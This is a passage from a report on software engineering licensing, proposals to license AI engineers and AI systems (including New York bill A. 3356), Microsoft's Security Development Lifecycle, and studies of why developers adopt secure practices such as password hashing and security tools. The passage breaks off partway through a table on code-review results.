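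The existing exams were a poor fit for software engineers. The first one tested fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and the strength of materials, which few computer science students had studied. A field could have its own version only if at least 100 accredited departments taught it, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited undergraduate programme in software engineering in the country. Updating an exam typically took three years. The examiners had also switched entirely to multiple-choice questions after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective grading. Such questions can test whether an engineer knows what a race condition is, but they can hardly test whether the engineer will think to look for one.

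Supporters of licensing reasonably replied that many software failures came from ignoring simple, well-accepted design principles, which an exam could test while researchers argued about the rest. They also argued that most people cannot judge an engineer's competence any better than a doctor's, and that a licence at least screens out the clearly unqualified. Some members of the ACM's own panel hoped that starting to license engineers would push the field to mature.

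The exemption was a harder objection to answer than the lack of an exam. Better research could eventually produce an exam, but the programmers who write most safety-critical software work for companies, so they would not have to take even a perfect one. The Texas rules applied mainly to consultants.

Four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Kennedy and Vardi, 2002) reported "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked the two Rice professors about licensing, and graduates at Texas software companies confirmed that it was basically invisible there. Kennedy and Vardi had opposed licensing from the start and had no data on software quality, so this is only testimony, but it fits the narrow reach of the law. They did report one consequence at Rice, where the course in "software engineering"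 had become a course in "software construction".

### The national exam

Some advocates still expected licensing to spread. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante predicted that at least ten states would require licences for some software engineers by 2013, and that all states probably would within a few years.

A consortium that included the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, began promoting software licences in 2007 and developed an exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the PE exams, first offered it in 2013. NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings, about 16 a year. Another 19 registered for April 2018. By then, NCEES had decided to end the exam after April 2019.

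NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists how many people took each annual exam for the first time in April 2017.

| Exam | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 15 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Chemical | 317 |

Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards do not regulate the work. He also suspected that few people with software engineering degrees were taking the fundamentals exam, which was required before the second. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, said that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for the fundamentals exam.

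The company exemption can't be the whole explanation, because it also covers chemical engineers at manufacturing firms, and chemical engineering had 21 times as many first-time candidates as software engineering. But chemical engineers study much of what the fundamentals exam covers anyway. A programmer had to spend months studying unrelated subjects to get a licence she did not need. In Rogers's terms, the licence had almost no relative advantage, and so few colleagues held one that imitation could not spread it.

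### Canada and Britain

Canadian provinces reserve the title of engineer and the practice of engineering for licence holders. According to a sidebar to Speed's article, Ontario and British Columbia opened their licences to software specialists in 1999. Ontario waived the requirement for an accredited engineering degree for people who passed written exams or had extra experience. These applicants also had to know the fundamentals of software design, digital systems and control theory, along with three of seven specialist areas.

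By 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialized in software, far more than later took the American exam. Most had trained in electrical or computer engineering, and few had studied computer science. The province had been better at attracting applicants than at deciding what they should know. No one had settled which software projects needed a licensed engineer in charge, although Canadian law required an engineer's seal on the plans for bridges and other critical structures.

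The dispute over the title was more heated. Canadian engineering regulators sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a programme called "software engineering" outside its engineering faculty. They objected only to the name and did not dispute the computer scientists' right to teach the subject. The parties eventually agreed to mediation.

Britain reserves the title "Chartered Engineer" for people on a professional register, which software engineers had been able to join for almost a decade by 1999. A British consultant reported in another sidebar to Speed's article that only a small minority had done so. Employers thought few people had chartered status, so they did not ask for it in job advertisements, and few people applied for it as a result.

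### Whether licensing improves quality

*The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) used census survey data and differences between state laws to estimate how licensing affected the wages and hours of civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012. The effects were small and often statistically insignificant, and Hur and colleagues concluded that the rules were too diffuse to affect wages or hours. Comparing failures in structures or software between states with strict and lax licensing rules would give the best evidence, but this is the closest study of engineers. If licensing barely changes who can work as an engineer, it is unlikely to change the quality of their work much, although using a seal could still make engineers more careful.

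Studies of other occupations have reached different conclusions about licensing. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised prices, but customers' willingness to pay rose enough to offset 80% of the increase. That suggests they thought the service had improved, though not enough to justify the higher price. Workers and customers together lost 12% of the total benefit they got from the occupation. The results looked better in occupations that more states license. But willingness to pay reflects only buyers' opinions, and unsafe software can also injure people who never bought it.

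The strongest health finding comes from a study of early American midwifery laws, which compared 22 states that licensed midwives with states that did not regulate them and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers. As the Mackinac Center points out, a licence in some of those states required only basic instruction from a local health professional, so the benefit may have come from training. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists both the midwife study and one of accountants, in which a stricter education rule had no effect on how long they stayed at a firm or how long they took to win promotion. The Mackinac Center also quotes an Obama administration review in which stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. Both organizations campaign against licensing rules, but they report the midwife result even though it runs against their position.

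Basic training may well help most when practitioners have had none before. If so, its benefits would be a weak argument for licensing people who already have computer science degrees, unless those degrees leave out safety.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that AI needs a licensed profession because companies reward engineers for speed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of diagnostic and forecasting tools, and at least one went from development to hospital use within four weeks. Sharma cites a review of 62 models that used chest images to detect the disease or predict its course. The review found none fit for clinical use. Under Sharma's plan, selling hospitals a tool with basic errors in its training or testing would be malpractice.

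The plan would have Congress create a federal licensing board and require a licence to build commercial AI products. Employees would also need a licence, unlike under the Texas scheme, which had little effect because it didn't cover them. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would be exempt because they do not sell to the public. The board would decide whether jobs such as compiling training data or testing models count as AI engineering. It would also oversee detailed technical standards and discipline engineers who broke them, with penalties from fines to loss of the licence. Injured people could sue an engineer for malpractice.

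NSPE similarly holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of a PE licence. In advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, it asked only for one licensed or certified person on each project with the authority to approve or reject it. NSPE has an obvious interest in making its members' credential compulsory, but this narrower requirement would be much easier to introduce, because a company could comply by hiring a few people instead of sending whole departments to sit exams.

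One objection is that engineers have little power over their employers, and only a handful of companies can afford to develop the most advanced AI. In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma replies that a hospital cannot cut its budget in a way that would force doctors to commit malpractice. An AI engineer could refuse an unsafe deadline on the same grounds, and a company that overruled her would risk liability itself. This works only if the next engineer would also have to refuse, which calls for specific standards that both could cite, such as a rule against releasing a medical model before a particular test. If engineers had only a general duty of care, the company could look for someone more accommodating.

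Large teams make it hard to decide who needs a licence. In 2002, Knight and Leveson asked whether a software licence should cover designers, coders, testers or managers. Sharma would apply the Hyatt rule and hold whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. But a civil engineer can recalculate the load on a beam before sealing the drawing, while according to Sharma, even the people who build an AI system cannot say exactly how it makes decisions. A seal on an AI system would therefore certify that the team had followed a sound process, and offer less assurance about the system itself.

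Critics also doubt that standards can keep up. The legal scholar Bryan Choi is sceptical of holding AI engineers to a professional standard while the field is young and has not agreed on one. Sharma replies that licensing can force a young field to mature, as some of the ACM's panel had hoped in 1999. Practitioners can also revise a guideline faster than a legislature can amend a law. Sharma's model for thorough standards is the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, but one edition took thousands of experts six years. A comparable effort begun in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would have finished only this year.

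Both sides agree that licensing would expose engineers to malpractice suits, which courts had rejected because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would then decide what good engineering is. Sharma expects the profession itself to decide, because malpractice law makes juries defer to customary practice and protects respectable minority views. Both predictions depend on whether AI engineers have settled customs. If they do not, few decisions would count as malpractice if the law protected every respectable view.

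Companies could also move the work abroad. A federal licence would stop them from picking the state with the most lenient rules, but a law that covered only engineers in the United States would not affect models built elsewhere. Congress could address this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any covered product sold in the country. Building plans work in roughly this way, since the agency that approves them requires a locally valid seal no matter where the engineer drew them. But the approving engineer would then have to vouch for a foreign team's work, which would make the problem of shared authorship worse.

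Sharma concedes that professions can use licences to keep out competitors and protect their own members, and that medical boards lack the money to supervise doctors properly. As safeguards, Sharma suggests generous funding, a board without a majority of practising AI engineers, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

### Licensing the system in New York

A state can also license the AI system and let the company choose its engineers. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), bill A. 3356, would require a licence to operate a "high-risk" system in the state. The definition covers AI that influences health care, drives vehicles, runs critical infrastructure, scores credit or assists the police, among many other uses. Developers of autonomous weapons would need the licence before they began work. If anyone can download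 a system's code, the platform hosting it would count as the operator.

Under the bill, New York's secretary of state could refuse a licence because of an applicant's ethics, experience or character. But the bill doesn't require engineers to pass an exam or hold a degree, and the licence belongs to the operator, usually a company.

Unlike a PE licence, the bill would directly require risk assessment. Each operator would appoint a board of at least five people, none of whom could be its own members, officers or directors. Every year the board would send the state a report listing every possible use of the system, intended or not, assessing the potential harm from each and setting out a plan to reduce it. A board member who misrepresented a risk could face a fine of up to $500, six months in jail or both. The operator would also need the state's written approval before changing how a system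 makes decisions, though the change would usually count as approved if the state did not respond within thirty business days.

Nobody could list every possible use of a general-purpose chatbot. The bill also asks for an assessment of each harm regardless of its probability, so a board would have little reason to separate the likely dangers from the remote ones. The board could most easily comply by writing a very long report that engineers never read. The requirement to get changes approved would probably affect engineers' work more, because they could not release an important change without describing its new risks.

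The bill has not come close to passing. Its sponsors introduced an earlier version as *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). LegiList's *A 3356* (2025) shows the current version in the Assembly's science and technology committee, with no action since January 7, 2026. Lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), the AI bills they passed mostly regulate particular uses, such as companion chatbots, rather than developers. The two-year session ends this month, after which the sponsors would have to introduce the bill a third time.

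## Security training and company mandates since 2002

Few programmers have needed a licence to work, but a company can set its own conditions for releasing a product. In 2002 Microsoft stopped work on Windows, taught its developers about security and had them search their code for flaws. Two years later it made a set of security checks compulsory for most of its software.

### The memo and the halt

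In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server. According to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, these attacks and the earlier "I Love You" virus led Bill Gates, then chairman, to write to all employees on January 15, 2002, telling them that security now came before new features. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the top of the company.

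Microsoft had been training developers before the memo. Howard (2000), in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*, described a central team that offered product groups education, tools and testing. Lipner, one of the company's security managers, recalled in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that this team had run training and helped with code and design reviews throughout the development of Windows XP. By the end of 2001, the team saw that it needed to do more.

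According to a USENIX conference slide citing The New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February. Accounts of how long they stopped differ. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) describes a month-long crash course, Howard and Lipner's *Inside the Windows security push* (2003) gives two months, and Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) gives 10 to 12 weeks. Very little of this time was spent on teaching. A class typically lasted half a day, and developers spent the rest of the time looking for ways to attack their product, reading code and testing it.

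### The Security Development Lifecycle

In January 2004 Microsoft turned its emergency security work into a routine process called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes its six phases.

1. **Requirements.** The central security team assigns the project an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with it until release.
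2. **Design.** Engineers work out which parts of the product an attacker could reach, turn off features that most customers don't need, and draw up threat models.
3. **Implementation.** Programmers follow coding rules, scan their code with tools that detect common errors, and review it by hand. They also feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks, which is called fuzzing.
4. **Verification.** When the features are finished, the team holds a "security push" and examines everything again, including old code that nobody changed for this version.
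5. **Release.** Two to six months before the product is complete, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the developers are supposed to go back to the phase that should have caught them.
6. **Response.** When someone reports a flaw after release, the team fixes it, works out how it got through, and updates the tools or the training if necessary.

Microsoft's rules covered any software that handled personal information, ran in an organization or connected to a network. Games for very young children were among the few exceptions. Engineers on covered products had to take security training every year. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Michael Howard called the process "absolutely mandatory" and said the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer.

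Microsoft's reviewers examined each covered product before it went on sale, whereas FDA inspectors sample a manufacturer's work. The reviewers also worked for Microsoft, so developers did not need to keep trade secrets from them.

### Threat modeling

Threat modeling is risk assessment for deliberate harm. Engineers list what an attacker might want to steal or damage, how the attacker could reach it, and how likely each attack is. Then they choose countermeasures and test them.

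In the invented hospital from the start of this report, an automatic check compares each drafted dose with a table of safe ranges. Pharmacists update the table through a web page. Someone with a stolen password could raise the upper limit for morphine, and the check would let a fatal dose through. The engineers judge that passwords get stolen fairly often and that the harm could be severe, so they require a second pharmacist to approve every change to the table. They then try to get around the approval themselves.

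Testing the assistant on 10,000 drafts would not have revealed this threat, because the table would have been correct during the test. A low failure rate is also no protection against attackers, who can cause the failure deliberately. Operators at Tyler rarely triggered the Therac-25 fault, but anyone who wanted to cause an overdose could have done so every time.

Lipner and Howard reported the opinion of Microsoft's central security team that threat modeling was the most valuable part of the SDL. They pointed out that bug counts understate its value, since much of its benefit comes from preventing flaws before any code is written. They also warned that a team would gain nothing from threat models it did not act on.

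### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw in software that customers already have. Microsoft's main evidence for the new process was a comparison between Windows 2000, which predated it, and Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. According to Microsoft, the number of bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days after release fell from 40 to 9. eWeek reported a different count, 62 against 24. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard said that the newer system had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year. The improvement was therefore about 60% to 80%, depending on what one counts. The web server needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default.

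These figures can't show how much the training contributed. The developers of Windows Server 2003 had attended classes, but they had also searched their code for weeks on the chairman's orders, used better scanning tools and faced a review before release. In eWeek's *Securing Windows Server 2003*, Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security business, attributed the results to the combination. The default settings alone could account for much of the effect. Lipner and Howard write that the Final Security Review significantly affected those settings, and a flaw in a feature that is switched off by default endangers fewer customers even if the code is no better.

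The counts also depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws. More people were probably looking in 2003 than in 2000 because of the worms, and if so, the real improvement was larger than the counts suggest. But Microsoft moved to monthly updates in October 2003, six months after it released Windows Server 2003. One bulletin can cover several flaws, so the new schedule may have lowered the count by encouraging the company to put more fixes in each bulletin.

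The teams behind two other products, the database SQL Server and the email server Exchange, each held a security push before releasing a large update. Lipner and Howard compared the bulletins for equal periods before and after the update and reported significant improvements. If these are real, a push can help even without the full SDL. But the improvements may also have come about because outsiders had found the easiest flaws in both products before the update. Lipner and Howard said it was too early to make conclusive claims.

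### How other companies took it up

Microsoft shared much of its method outside the company. Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, wrote a secure programming curriculum that Microsoft says it shared with customers and the rest of the industry. The second edition of their book, *Writing Secure Code*, came out in December 2002 and included lessons from that year's security pushes, according to a timeline in eWeek. Partners and customers also asked for the training materials. Some employees took their knowledge to other companies. Window Snyder, who co-wrote Microsoft's book on threat modeling, later worked on security at Mozilla and Apple. Her career is an example of normative pressure.

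Other companies rarely adopted the SDL in full. According to survey text reposted by SECURITM, most look at several published methods, including Microsoft's, and adapt them. Rogers would have called this adaptation re-invention.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a survey that lets companies compare their software security work with that of others. It began in 2008 with interviews at nine companies. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility* (Weir, Migues and Williams) describes how assessors conduct about 20 interviews at a company and decide which of more than 100 activities it performs well enough to get credit. The company then receives a scorecard that compares it with similar firms. This lets managers see and imitate practices that would otherwise stay hidden inside each company.

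Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the latest edition, covers 111 organizations. About 90% of them have security checkpoints in their development process, and 86% use automated code review tools. About 55% put security terms in all their contracts with software suppliers, so customers' demands now also help spread security practices. Only 32% use a defined process to analyse the design of their software, the activity in the report closest to the threat modeling that Microsoft's staff valued most. And 27% require yearly refresher training, as Microsoft did in 2005.

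These companies chose to take part, and only companies that already have a software security group can do so. Most are large, and an ordinary software company probably does less. The mix of participants also changes, which makes trends hard to interpret. Security Magazine's *Software security awareness training is at an all-time low* reported that the share of companies offering this training had fallen from 100% in 2008 to 51.2%. But the 2008 figure covered only nine companies, and Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) explains that the researchers had picked them because they were known to be highly effective. Weir and colleagues likewise suspect that the average number of activities fell between 2012 and 2016 because less advanced companies were joining.

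The share of companies offering awareness training rose between the last two editions only because the pool shrank, from 121 companies to 111. The number offering the training went from about 62 to 61. Black Duck (2026) describes this in its latest announcement as the training beginning to rebound.

BSIMM also counts activities, not flaws or break-ins, so it shows what is common among large companies but not what works. Black Duck, which runs the survey and sells security products, suggests that companies consider the most common activities. A company that follows this advice is responding to mimetic pressure, the pressure to copy other companies.

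### Security champions

In the BSIMM data that Weir and colleagues studied, the median company had 800 developers and a central security group of six. A group that small cannot follow every developer's work, so many companies appoint security champions, members of a development team who promote security within it alongside their usual job. According to SAFECode's *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, a champion makes sure that somebody runs the security tests and can interpret the results. Champions also coach their colleagues and may review code and designs. In terms of the Bass model, they ought to increase imitation, because the team can watch a teammate do the work.

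Companies with security champions score higher on BSIMM. In the 2025 edition, 90% of the top-scoring fifth had a champions programme, compared with 32% of the bottom fifth, as Information Security Buzz reported. Synopsys' *BSIMM Trends and Recommendations* reports that companies with a programme scored 25% higher on average. Part of the difference comes from the scoring itself, because running a champions programme and training the champions both count towards the score. A company with the money and will to run a programme is also likely to do more security work of other kinds.

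*Security Champions Without Support* (Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when a large e-commerce company appointed champions in five development teams. The researchers used a standard checklist to measure which security practices each team adopted, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between teams, as did the champions' knowledge and commitment to the role, but five teams are too few to show how much of the variation was due to the champions. All the champions felt that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. A champion without that support may have to rely on the goodwill of colleagues who want to finish on time. Support is also where Microsoft's arrangement differed most. A security buddy there belonged to the central team, told the project's managers whether its security work was on track,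 and had the Final Security Review to back up any advice.

Weir and colleagues found that many companies had started or abandoned a champions programme between assessments, and that the median company had no champions.

### What training changes

Lipner and Howard thought training was essential because new graduates could not write secure software. Even those who had studied security were more likely to know about encryption algorithms than about buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A mandate to search for flaws would achieve little if engineers could not recognize them.

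Developers who understand security may still write insecure code. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 20 students wrote code to store passwords. Half believed the study was about the usability of a programming interface, and the experimenters told the other half to store the passwords securely. Students who understood the security concepts did not always produce a secure solution. In a related study, years of experience with Java made no significant difference to security. The reference material developers used seems to have mattered more. In a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

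Workshops for whole teams have had more encouraging results. *Interventions for Long Term Software Security* describes six hours of workshops, spread over three months, at three software organizations. The researchers interviewed participants beforehand, immediately afterwards and a year later. They concluded that the workshops could help teams with little or no security experience, and that the improvement lasted. In an earlier case study by Weir, Blair and colleagues, a similar effort took only half a day of the team's time and less than two days of a facilitator's. A year is a long follow-up for research of this kind, but the researchers delivered the workshops themselves and relied on what people told them. Participants may have remembered the lessons and wanted to please the researchers, even if their code had as many flaws as before.

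Newer experiments have tighter designs but still do not settle whether training improves working engineers' code. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) used AI to insert a security weakness into students' own project code, then randomly assigned students to study either that code or a textbook example of the same weakness. The students then filled in a survey, so the experiment is about their understanding rather than the code they write. *Security Incentivization* (2026) is about code, but it tests rewards instead of teaching. It divided 84 students at the University of Klagenfurt into 14 teams and rewarded eight for reducing security issues and six for general code quality. None of the students had received formal security education.

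More than twenty years after Microsoft's memo, companies still report a lack of security awareness, the problem that training is meant to solve. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter interviewed 19 experts at 12 companies in Germany for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) and found that this lack of awareness was among the main difficulties, along with complexity and unsuitable processes.

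Microsoft's experience suggests that training works best when engineers have to use it immediately. The company offered training before 2002 and found the results inadequate. Lipner and Howard reported that classes were especially effective when a whole team took them just before a security push, and they thought the team learned from the push as well as from the class. Many companies are now replacing courses of several days with short lessons that developers take when a problem comes up. This also keeps the training close to the work, but it relies on the developer noticing the problem.

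### An experiment with a code of ethics

Professional codes are a cheaper way to raise awareness than courses. The ACM revised its code of ethics in 2018 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

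Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers randomly chose about half to read a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text, and told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, such as how much user data to collect or whether to report a problem. The code made no statistically significant difference to any decision, among either students or professionals.

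One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when the cars detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organization.

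The experiment had participants read a document once and make hypothetical choices, so it is weak evidence about a proper ethics course. It also had only about fifty professionals in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points on any one question. Studies in other fields have had mixed results, and several found that people who had a code in front of them made fewer unethical decisions.

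Real cases may influence engineers more than principles do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues did not control which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned it, so they could not check the result among professionals. If the result holds, security courses could make more use of a company's own accidents. About 20% of the companies in the BSIMM data used theirs in training between 2015 and 2020.

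## Why developers used or ignored security tools since 2013

The X server, the program that draws windows on many Unix and Linux computers, contained a buffer overrun from 1991 to 2014. On some systems it could let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Developers found it with cppcheck, a free tool that reads code and points out likely mistakes. Cppcheck had been available since 2009, and several other tools could have caught the flaw before that. Witschey and colleagues introduce their survey of security tools with this example and ask why it took 23 years for anyone to use such a tool.

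Security tools can detect a buffer overrun for a developer who has never heard of one, which should reduce the need for training, but only if someone runs the tools, reads the warnings and acts on them. Researchers have used interviews, a survey and several experiments to study why developers do or don't do this. How much developers worry about security seems to matter less than what their colleagues do, what their manager or client asks for, and when the warning appears.

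### What 42 developers told interviewers

Before the survey, members of the same research group used Rogers's theory of diffusion to guide interviews with 42 professional developers. Some complained about the tools themselves. One avoided a tool because its interface made simple tasks "a nightmare", and others did not think a tool was worth the time it took to install.

Many of the other reasons were social. In some companies developers thought it was cool to try new security tools, while in others the culture encouraged them to stick to approved ones. Developers who often dealt with security experts felt more responsible for security. Some saw no need for tools because only trusted people could log in to their software, but an attacker with a stolen password could log in too. Every interviewee whose employer required security tools used them.

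Interviews can reveal why developers use or ignore security tools, but not which reasons matter most. A manager deciding whether to buy a tool that is easier to use or write a company standard, for example, could not tell from 42 interviews which would increase tool use more.

### What predicted tool use

For the first round of the survey, Witschey and colleagues reached developers at 14 companies through contacts there. Of the 194 who answered the question about tool use, 130 never or almost never used security tools. To find more users, the researchers sent a shorter version to five mailing lists for security tools and offered a $15 gift card to the first 50 respondents from each list. The gift cards seem to have attracted automated responses. The researchers discarded 313 replies that had taken less than five minutes and kept 61.

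Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about what might influence tool use. In the first round, 39 of the 70 statements correlated with tool use, so only those 39 went into the second round. All 39 still predicted tool use when the researchers combined the two samples.

The survey reports the strength of each prediction as an odds ratio, which is the number by which the odds are multiplied when agreement rises by one step. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Suppose that 20% of the developers who neither agree nor disagree with a statement use security tools. With an odds ratio of 4.46, the odds among those who agree are 0.25 × 4.46, or about 1.1, which is a 53% chance. Among those who strongly agree, the chance is 83%. With an odds ratio of 1.49, the chances are only 27% and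 36%. In this example, an odds ratio of 4.46 means that developers who agree are about 2.6 times as likely to use security tools as those who neither agree nor disagree, not 4.46 times.

| What the developer agreed with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Has seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| Superiors expect her to use them | 4.37 |
| The tools are cost-effective | 3.95 |
| Actively looks for information about them | 3.70 |
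| The tools make her job easier | 3.62 |
| Colleagues who use them have more prestige | 3.16 |
| Employer often holds training on the tools | 2.65 |
| Often hears about tools from other developers | 2.44 |
| Often hears about tools from managers | 2.41 |
| Learned about the tools at university | 2.08 |
| Is personally responsible for her software's security | 1.91 |
| Superiors reward her for secure software | 1.84 |
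| Works on software that needs to be very secure | 1.49 |
| Insecure software would cause customers problems | 1.46 |

The statements closest to risk awareness were among the weaker predictors of tool use. Developers who thought a flaw in their software would hurt customers were only a little more likely to use tools that could find one. Feeling personally responsible was a somewhat better predictor. Years of experience made no significant difference.

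Seeing other people use security tools predicted tool use better than training at work did, and training at work predicted it better than university courses did. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the project, explained in Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* that watching a coworker use a tool is a better testimonial than an outside recommendation. Managers mattered too. Rogers warned that people may circumvent an order from above, and hospital staff often bypass the barcode scanners they are supposed to use to identify patients and drugs. But Witschey and colleagues suggest that developers obey because they generally believe security tools help them do their work.

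### How far to trust the survey

The biggest problem is the second sample, which came from security tool mailing lists. Of its 61 members, 59 used security tools, making up almost half of all tool users in the combined data, while the other two were among 132 non-users. The survey therefore partly compares subscribers with ordinary employees, and subscribers are bound to look for information about tools and see what others do with them. All 39 statements already correlated with tool use in the company sample, so the mailing lists did not create these associations, but they may well have inflated the odds ratios.

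The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a developer who starts using a tool will probably begin to notice colleagues who use it. One strong predictor is partly circular, since the survey counted automatic analysis as tool use. Developers who agreed that tools analysed their software whenever they built or tested it had three times the odds of using tools.

Because many of the 39 influences overlap, the researchers also combined them all in one model. Seeing what others do with the tools remained the strongest influence, with an odds ratio of 3.69, followed by the belief that tools make the job easier, at 2.91. Superiors' expectations dropped out of the model, perhaps because they overlap with automatic analysis, which stayed in. Being able to easily observe colleagues had an odds ratio of 3.36 on its own but 0.34 in the combined model, which would mean that it discourages tool use.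 The researchers suspect that this reversal came from the way they filled in missing answers, which is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the combined model too.

*Understanding the Social Aspects of Software Security* (Yousefi, 2021) supports the general finding about colleagues and managers. It describes interviews with 28 practitioners, who needed more support from their organizations, peers and managers before they would adopt more security practices.

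### Asking for a secure password store

Experiments can test what developers do, rather than what they say about themselves in surveys and interviews. Several experiments have used the same routine task of storing users' passwords.

A website should store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, because anyone who steals a database of readable passwords could log in as any user. Before hashing, the program should add a salt, a random string that differs for each user, so that an attacker cannot look up common passwords in a ready-made table. The function should also be slow, so that guessing passwords takes a long time.

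*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment with 20 students. Ten received no security instruction, and none of them protected the passwords. Five of those ten were using Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords safely, but did not use that function. Of the ten who received the instruction, seven hashed the passwords in some way and four met the researchers' standard, although one of those four programs did not work.

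Lack of skill was not the whole explanation. In a pilot run, students filled in a questionnaire about password security after finishing, and some then went back and secured their code.

A follow-up brought the total to 40 students and found the same pattern. None of the 20 students who weren't told to store the passwords securely did so, compared with 12 of the 20 who were. But 15 of the 28 students whose code was insecure said they would have done better for a real employer.

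To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019) pretended to be a sports-photo company that had just lost its developer, and hired 43 freelancers online to finish its registration page. They excluded one freelancer who had suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers given a security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with four of the 21 given none. When the researchers then asked 14 of the uninstructed freelancers for secure storage, ten added hashing. One freelancer said it was "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes, while another asked for €20 more.

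The first comparison may overstate the effect of the security instruction, because freelancers saw the job description before they accepted. At the lower fee, 11 of 31 took the job when the description mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it did not. Those who did not know how to store passwords may have turned down the security version. Selection cannot explain the improvement after the second request, because the ten freelancers who changed their code had already accepted the job without the instruction.

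Asking did much less to improve the quality of the protection. Of the 13 freelancers who hashed passwords after the original instruction, five used MD5, a function so fast that an attacker can try billions of guesses, and only five met industry standards. Eight freelancers in the whole study used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. One of them thought it was "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice.

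The freelancers also showed that self-reports can be unreliable. Of the 30 who said they store passwords securely even if nobody tells them to, 14 had first submitted insecure code.

*The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* (Rauf, Petre and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that awareness and knowledge are not enough to make people act. For most developers, security is a secondary task that competes with the work their employer is waiting for. The paper also cites a long-term study of one organization that gave its developers security audits and workshops. The managers assumed that security was now part of the job, but the developers went back to their daily tasks and never had time to work on it in detail.

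### An instruction and a checklist

Code review gives a team a second chance to find flaws, because another developer reads and comments on a change before it goes into a product. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. It hashed passwords with MD5, and after a database error it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file.

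The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also worked through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the code, as in real life, and the other had seven, all relevant.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
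|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
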